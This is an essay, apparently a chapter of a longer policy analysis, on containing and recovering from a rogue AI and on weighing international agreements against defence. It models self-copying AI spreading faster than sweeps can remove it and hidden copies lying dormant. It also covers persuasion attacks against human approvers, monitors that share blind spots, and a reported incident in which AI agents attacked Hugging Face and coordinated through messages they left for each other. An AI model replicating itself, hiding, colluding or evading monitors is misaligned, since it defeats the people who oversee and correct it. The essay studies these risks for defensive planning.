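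Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that automatic shutdowns are best suited to accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. He compares these shutdowns to the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. In an accident, disconnecting the systems usually ends the danger, so a false alarm does limited harm. If the shutdown mechanism breaks, it should disconnect the systems by default. But an AI that is deliberately resisting can adapt to each measure. In that case, he wants people to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they are sure it has worked.

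### If copies have spread

Kill switches are much less useful once a rogue AI has copied itself to computers that its developer does not control. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of copies doubles every day and that defenders need ten days to prepare and carry out a sweep to remove them. In that time, each copy becomes 1,024. To stop the number from growing, each sweep would have to remove at least 1,023 of every 1,024 copies, or more than 99.9 per cent. If each sweep removed only 99 per cent, about ten times as many copies would remain after each sweep as after the previous one.

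More generally, a sweep has to remove at least 1 − 2^(−T/D) of the copies, where T is the time between sweeps and D is the time in which the copies double.

| Copies double every | Share to remove if defenders sweep daily | Every 3 days | Every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 5 days | 13% | 34% | 75% |
| 10 days | 7% | 19% | 50% |

The alarming result depends on both fast growth and a slow response. Defenders who could sweep every day would need to remove only half the copies each time. They could also slow the growth by fixing the software flaws that let copies into new computers. If that lengthened the doubling time from one day to ten, a sweep every ten days would also need to remove only half.

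The example assumes that the copies never run out of computers. If each copy needed eight frontier AI chips, a single copy that doubled daily would fill all 20.2 million such chips in the world in about three weeks. Growth would have to slow well before then, and owners would probably notice that something else was using their most expensive machines. A model that could run on home computers would have far more machines to spread to, but would also tend to be less capable.

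Some copies may be harder to find than others. If 5 per cent were too well hidden for any sweep to find, and they kept doubling daily, then in a little over four days they could replace every copy the defenders had removed. Repeating the same sweep would achieve very little, so defenders would have to find a way to stop the hidden copies from spreading.

### Why the global countermeasures do poorly

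In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He considers three options: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI.

**Electromagnetic pulse.** Delaney mentions the pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion as a way to sabotage American AI. The pulse would be strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Windowless metal walls reduce the field inside a building to a tenth, so the data centres might survive while the power grid failed. People would lose the communications and electricity they needed to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate. If people knew which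 data centres the AI was using, they could cut the power to those instead.

**Internet shutdown.** Shutting down the internet could keep an AI from making more copies and coordinating them, but there is no central switch. The United States would need control of most of the large companies that route traffic, many of them foreign. It has more influence over the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its main servers are based there. But stored copies would keep much of the directory working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Breaking the physical connections would mean disabling more than 600 submarine cables, over 1,000 exchange points and many private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to hunt for it without the internet.

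**Specialised AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of program. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He thinks these have a better chance than the other options, but both are speculative. A clever enough rogue AI might wipe out the vermin. A hunter independent enough to keep up with the rogue AI might itself escape control, while a closely restricted one might be too weak. The hunter's main advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

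Vermeer concludes that present methods probably would not work, so preventing such a crisis is essential. His argument is strong for an AI that has already spread worldwide, but he deliberately left out local measures, such as disconnecting networks or cutting power to data centres, and anything that needs long negotiations with other governments. He expects quick action by many countries to work better than any of the three options, provided they have planned it together beforehand.

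### Recovering without restarting the AI

Gruetzemacher warns that copies of a contained AI could lie dormant and resume when people restore the networks, undoing the containment, so he wants people to eliminate the AI before they lift the restrictions. He would use Vermeer's hunter/killer programs mainly for this elimination, because they cannot cut off an AI's power or connections quickly enough to contain it. The surest method would be to leave the networks off or replace the equipment, which would be extraordinarily expensive.

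Every extra day of a shutdown would also do harm. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital networks for several days could badly disrupt supply chains, and that losing electricity would threaten medical care, food and water. Knowing this, leaders might hesitate too long, so he argues that preparing for a shutdown makes them more likely to order one in time.

A simple calculation with invented numbers supports him. Suppose a rogue AI would do 20 units of damage, and a shutdown would prevent 10 of them but do one unit of damage itself. Leaders should then order the shutdown once they are more than 10 per cent sure that the threat is real. If food stocks and backup systems reduced the harm from the shutdown to 0.2 units, they could act at 2 per cent. The lower threshold matters because good evidence may arrive late, as it did at OpenAI.

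Gruetzemacher also wants engineers to make a permanent loss of control harder. Power stations would keep manual switches that no software can override. Robots would have a hardware check that stops them working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. He considers such measures much easier politically than a slowdown in AI development, and they can begin now. But many would do little good unless most countries adopted them, and he leaves out detection, which was the weak step in July 2026.

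### Safeguards against a superintelligence

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more hopeful about safeguards installed in advance. They start from the fact that even a superintelligence has to obey the laws of physics and the limits of computation. In their example, Alice sends Bob a secret message, which an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt stronger encryption. Finally they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. Intelligence alone cannot break this code, because without the key every message of the same length is equally possible.

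AIvan would then have to get the key from the equipment or from a person. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve any important action, since persuasion is uncertain and a failed attempt may expose the AI. If AIvan had an independent 10 per cent chance of persuading each of three people, it would persuade all three once in a thousand attempts. If it tried 1,000 such sites, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one, but hundreds of people would have refused it, and any of them could have raised the alarm.

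This reasoning depends on the attempts being independent and on people recognising them. If an argument or threat worked on one person, the AI could use it on the others. It might also pose as a colleague with a routine request. Some of the proposed methods have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet, for instance, reached Iranian equipment that had no internet connection.

The number of things people would have to protect is an even greater difficulty. Weapons, water supplies, chemical plants and self-driving cars could all become dangerous if an attacker controlled them, and securing them would take years. A superintelligence might also use a new pathogen or some other invention that requires no break-in. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their idea as a hypothesis. They hope the safeguards would slow an attacker and make it easier to detect, but they do not claim that perfect protection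 is possible.

Within those limits, the idea is worth pursuing, at least for the few systems where one failure could kill millions, such as nuclear weapons controls. The same safeguards would work regardless of who built the AI or whether it was acting alone or for a hostile state. An international agreement can't offer that protection if one country breaks it, nor can a solution to alignment if one developer ignores it.

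### Would other AI systems stop a bad one?

Drexler expected AI systems to control other AI systems, and Buterin hopes that rival AIs nearly as capable as the strongest one could resist it. Together, the rivals might have far more computing power than a rogue AI could steal, and their owners could use them to repair networks before an attack. Hugging Face's experience gives this idea some support, since AI helped the company find and understand an attack.

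The break-in shows that having many AI systems around is no protection if nobody has given them the job of stopping each other. As agents in separate tests discovered messages that others had left, they joined in and shared their findings. Agents running on both GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model took part. They had similar tasks and every reason to cooperate, so their behaviour does not show that AI systems built as guards would also join in.

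Guards can also share blind spots. Axios reports in its article on kill switches that Anthropic tested an AI monitor on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20. With an independent one-in-three chance of catching each attack in each trial, it would have missed only about 2 per cent of them in all ten. Because it missed half the attacks every time, more copies of the same monitor would have added little. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. Guards from different developers might do better together, unless those developers had trained them in similar ways or on one another's output.

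How much other AI systems could help depends on the opponent:

| | Today's agents | A capable rogue AI with equally capable rivals | A superintelligence far ahead of its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Possible within days, if people act on alarms | Harder, because it may hide; rival AI systems could help to look for it | It might stay hidden until nobody could stop it |
| Attributing | Easy once the developer recognises its own model | Uncertain if copies run on stolen computers | Perhaps obvious, but too late |
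| Containing | The developer can usually switch them off | Depends on how fast copies spread and how quickly countries act together | Only safeguards that people had installed beforehand could help |
| Recovering | Days or weeks of repairs | Months, with a risk that hidden copies return | Perhaps impossible |

Against today's rogue agents, other AI systems are useful mainly for detecting and investigating them, and people can usually do the rest. Other AI systems matter most against a capable rogue AI that has rivals. Buterin's argument requires some of those rivals to be trustworthy. Even if they are, people would need to have given them computing power, access to the threatened networks and clear authority to act, all before the crisis began. Companies and governments could arrange that access and authority now.

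Weaker AI systems might protect particular machines from a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else, but they would probably not regain control once it was lost. A second superintelligence might regain control, but only if its developer had solved the alignment problem that the rogue AI's builders failed to solve. Scher and colleagues expect such defences to come too late.

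## How to divide effort between agreements and defence

People choosing a career, awarding a grant or setting a government budget have to decide without knowing whether agreements or defence is more achievable. The useful comparison is how much risk another year of work or another million dollars would remove in each area.

### A simple model

Take one danger that will cause a catastrophe unless states prevent it by agreement or defenders stop it. An agreement holds with probability t, and defence suffices with probability d. If the two are independent, the probability of catastrophe is

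(1 − t)(1 − d)

Adding one percentage point to d removes 1 − t points of risk, and adding one to t removes 1 − d. The table assumes that t is 10 per cent. Its last column gives the most effort that adding a point to t can take, relative to adding a point to d, before d becomes the better choice.

| Chance that defence suffices (d) | Risk of catastrophe | Removed by a point added to t | Removed by a point added to d | Highest worthwhile price of t relative to d |
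|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points | 0.56 |
| 20% | 72% | 0.8 points | 0.9 points | 0.89 |
| 5% | 85.5% | 0.95 points | 0.9 points | 1.06 |

The top row might describe misuse and the bottom row a rogue superintelligence. The figures are invented, but Daniel Kokotajlo's views follow the same pattern. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he expects well-funded defenders with better AI to beat most criminals and terrorists, with biological weapons as a possible exception. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present conditions. Anyone who worries mainly about misuse should therefore work on defence unless agreements are much easier to advance. For superintelligence, the two are almost equally valuable, so the choice depends on which is easier to advance.

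Nobody can measure that cost well. Engineers can roughly estimate how better ventilation would affect an epidemic, but a year of diplomacy may achieve nothing or a great deal. If every point always cost the same, dividing the money would be a mistake. Suppose t and d both start at 10 per cent and a funder can buy 40 more points. Putting them all into one goal leaves a 45 per cent risk, while splitting them equally leaves 49 per cent. The case for funding both depends on diminishing returns. The first projects in a neglected field usually achieve more than the last ones in a crowded field.

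It is also unrealistic to treat t and d as independent, since slow AI progress would help both diplomats and defenders. Suppose progress is equally likely to be slow, with t at 18 per cent and d at 90 per cent, or fast, with t at 2 per cent and d at 10 per cent. The averages are still 10 and 50 per cent, but the risk is 48 per cent instead of 45 per cent. About nine-tenths of that risk comes from the fast case, so projects that would produce results within a year or two deserve extra weight.

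### Plans for different amounts of political will

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, including Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. It gives an American president who takes office in 2029 five options. Roughly speaking, the later ones in this list need more political will:

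- **Plan D:** companies race to superintelligence as fast as they can.
- **Plan C:** the United States uses up its lead of a few months on safety rules, but still races China.
- **Plan B:** the United States does the same and also sabotages Chinese projects to gain time.
- **Plan A:** the two countries verify a joint slowdown, publish their AI research and regulate their own companies.
- **Plan S:** governments shut down the development of more advanced AI.

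The AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* recommends Plan A rather than predicting it, but calls it "plausible enough to aim for". The authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if such a plan happens. These figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments make such a deal and it succeeds, so the 10 per cent in the table is close to what some supporters of a deal believe.

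According to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt agrees that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but thinks it is worth pushing for. His best reason is that even a partial or badly executed deal would help, because verification and openness about research could achieve a lot on their own.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects that people using AI to help study alignment will settle on wrong answers, but he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to adopt Plan S. Kokotajlo would move towards Plan S if he became convinced that agreements could last for decades.

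Another way to choose is to ask which plan needs the fewest things to go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* favours "Off Switch and Halt" by that test. This is a proposal by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher for governments to build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. Counting conditions is a sensible start, but their probabilities matter too. Three independent conditions that each have an 80 per cent chance of being met have about a 50 per cent chance of all being met, which is better than a single condition with a 30 per cent chance.

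### How an agreement can help defenders, or leave them worse off

Even an agreement that eventually fails can give defenders time. Suppose that, besides the 10 per cent chance of a lasting agreement, there is a 20 per cent chance of one that collapses after five years, and that those years would raise d from 50 to 70 per cent. The risk then falls from 45 to 41 per cent. Project Glasswing is evidence that a head start helps, since selected defenders used theirs to find thousands of serious software flaws. It also shows that people can easily waste a head start, because volunteers repaired flaws far more slowly than they were reported.

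A failed agreement can also make matters worse, as Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, governments would hold back AI software from about 2030 but keep building chips. The world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The plan estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement of AI by AI about five times faster. A runaway that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and a day or less if it collapsed in 2040.

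Plan A's remedy is for each country to put its new data centres where its rival can destroy them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Davidson doubts that either government would destroy the other's data centres to enforce the deal, because it would lose its own too. He leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, since governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them.

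How much this matters depends on d. If defence has only a 5 per cent chance against a rogue superintelligence, a faster race can't lower that chance by much. But a badly designed agreement could do great harm when it fails if defence would probably have worked. People who are optimistic about defence should therefore care more about how an agreement ends than about whether governments sign one.

Some tools help with both agreements and defence. Records of chip locations help inspectors count chips, and could help defenders find machines that a rogue AI has taken over. Defenders learn about new kinds of attack from incident reports, which also give governments a shared picture of the danger. In July 2026 OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only after the two companies exchanged information, which is some evidence that routine reporting would help. Mazarr includes both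 incident monitoring and mutual restraint in his strategy for resilience. Kokotajlo wants the US government to start on chip tracking, whistleblower protection and hiring AI experts now, without waiting for China.

### How each goal can harm the other

A politician who believes that filters and software repairs will be enough has less reason to support limits on AI. There is little direct evidence of how strong this effect is. Climate policy is a loose comparison, because governments pay both to cut emissions and to adapt to a warmer world. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. Donors can evidently support both, but the figure doesn't show how much more they would have spent on cutting emissions if adaptation weren't an option.

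With d at 50 per cent, defence work does more good than harm in the model unless its political side effect takes more than 1.8 points from t for each point the work adds to d. With d at 5 per cent, the limit is about 0.95 points. An ordinary loss of enthusiasm for a treaty would probably be smaller than that. The greater danger is a defence that works against one threat and makes people feel safe from another. Stockpiled masks, for example, may raise d for a terrorist attack but do almost nothing against a superintelligence. If a government decides that it no longer needs a treaty because it has the masks, the risk from superintelligence rises.

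Defenders can also lose allies over talk of a ban. Toner thinks advocates of nonproliferation lose credibility when they talk about terrorists but mainly fear an AI takeover. Zvi collected objections to Plan A, including the claim that controls on compute amount to authoritarianism and a dislike of anything that resembles a slowdown or pause. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog found constant monitoring by the American and Chinese governments at least as frightening as superintelligence. Such comments don't establish how common the objection is.

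Campaigners can reduce the damage by saying which threat they mean and what they would not restrict. Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagreed with parts of Plan A but praised its proposals to share research and spread access to AI, so a plan for limits can still appeal to people in the industry. A group that helps hospitals with computer security may also do better by staying out of the argument over a ban, since it needs the cooperation of companies on both sides.

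### Where the money and staff are

Most of the large sums announced so far are for defence. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, has committed an initial $25 billion to two programmes, one for life sciences and one for AI resilience. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Its list of uses for that money includes diseases, resilience and community programmes as well as help for people who lose work to AI, although the headline of Beaty (2026), *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, mentions only jobs.

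Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, left frontier research that month to run the resilience work. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he calls resilience "the work of our generation". Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* reports that biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety are among the first areas he will fund, and the programme also covers AI's effects on young people. Its first grants may be smaller than the foundation's science funding. *OpenAI Foundation launches 130M AI resilience push*, from the aggregator Blockchain News, puts them at over $130 million, but that figure is uncertain. By mid-September the foundation had announced at least $225 million for science: $100 million in April, starting with Alzheimer's disease, and more than $125 million for health data, which Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) describe in *Public Data for Health*.

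OpenAI promised a larger amount on 3 September, less than two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that the company will provide $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, training and technical support. The first recipients will include water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments and community banks, many of which have old equipment and few security staff. But OpenAI sets the price of its own tools, so the programme may cost it much less than $1 billion. The tools also will not replace outdated pumps or pay for more staff.

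Comparable spending totals for treaty work are hard to find. The most detailed proposals come from small teams. Four people wrote the MIRI draft treaty, and six wrote *AI 2040*, which took up most of the AI Futures Project's time for a year. ControlAI and a group inspired by the Baruch Plan also work on proposals. Counting authors leaves out engineers, lobbyists and officials, but treaty work probably still receives far less money than OpenAI has promised for defence.

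This gap is a reason for independent donors to favour agreements, particularly verification, more than they would based on the table alone. A nonprofit that owns a large stake in an AI company is unlikely to fund campaigns to stop AI development. Donors should still look for neglected parts of defence, such as clearing Project Glasswing's backlog of repairs, where roughly $40 million might pay for the engineers to do it.

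For an individual, fit with the work often matters more than the percentages. Even if d is 50 per cent, somebody who would add twice as much to t as to d should work on agreements. A chip engineer who could build inspection devices may well be in that position, but a water engineer or a vaccine specialist almost certainly isn't.

### Preparing for a change in political will

Preparing for an agreement can be worthwhile even if one is unlikely today, because a crisis could quickly change the odds. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of *AI 2040*, makes this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. He borrows it from the economist Milton Friedman, who said that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever already has a plausible plan.

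The attack on Hugging Face is the best recent test of how governments and companies react to such an incident. Within about two months, senators had proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, Amodei had called for a slowdown and OpenAI had offered its $1 billion. But no government imposed binding limits on frontier training. Help for defenders came first, probably because a company could provide it without anyone else's consent. The attack killed nobody, so it is weak evidence of how governments would react to a disaster.

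A disaster would not necessarily lead to an agreement either. In RAND's exercises, players who blamed China for an attack prepared for conflict, while those who blamed a rogue AI wanted to cooperate with China. The same disaster could therefore lead a president to Plan B or Plan A, depending on what investigators found and whether the other government believed them. An attack by terrorists using an open-weight model might lead to joint work against terrorism and stricter controls on access, but not to a halt in frontier AI development.

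Some invented numbers illustrate how much preparation might reduce risk. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an incident makes both governments willing to negotiate seriously. Suppose also that their chance of then reaching a lasting agreement is 10 per cent if they start from nothing and 30 per cent if the terms and equipment are ready. Preparation then raises t by 6 percentage points, which reduces risk by 5.7 points if d is 5 per cent and by 3 points if d is 50 per cent.

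Equipment takes the longest to prepare. Inspectors could already confirm that chips are switched off, but switching them off would deprive people of services they depend on, and support for the agreement might not last. Kokotajlo estimates that a crash programme would need 6 to 18 months to get the new inspection systems and data centres working. Alexander estimates that the necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away and has recommended grants to organisations that are developing it. If engineers begin only after an incident, politicians may have lost interest by the time they finish.

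Several things should be ready beforehand:

- Kits that let existing data centres serve customers but not carry out large training runs.
- Auditing devices that report whether an operator has broken the rules, without revealing anything else.
- A short interim agreement that two governments could sign within weeks, with limits for the first few months and terms for ending it safely.
- Investigators whom both governments trust to establish what caused an incident.
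- Backup power, food stocks and practised emergency plans, in case the incident is still going on.

Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that the equipment would then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Donors can pay for prototypes, but only governments and large companies can pay for the rest. Governments could start cheaply by announcing that they may require this equipment in future data centres, which would give companies a reason to develop it.

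Kokotajlo also proposes an early domestic limit under which AI companies might have to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers, leaving at most 20 per cent for research. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. That argument is plausible where Chinese developers copy American models but weaker for original Chinese research, and the American lead is only about six months.

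Governments may never use much of the verification equipment if no crisis comes, but repaired software and cleaner air are useful either way. A government should therefore spend most of its money on defence, which has to reach thousands of hospitals, utilities and towns. It should give verification and diplomacy a smaller budget, protected from year to year, because it cannot buy either 6 to 18 months after a crisis.
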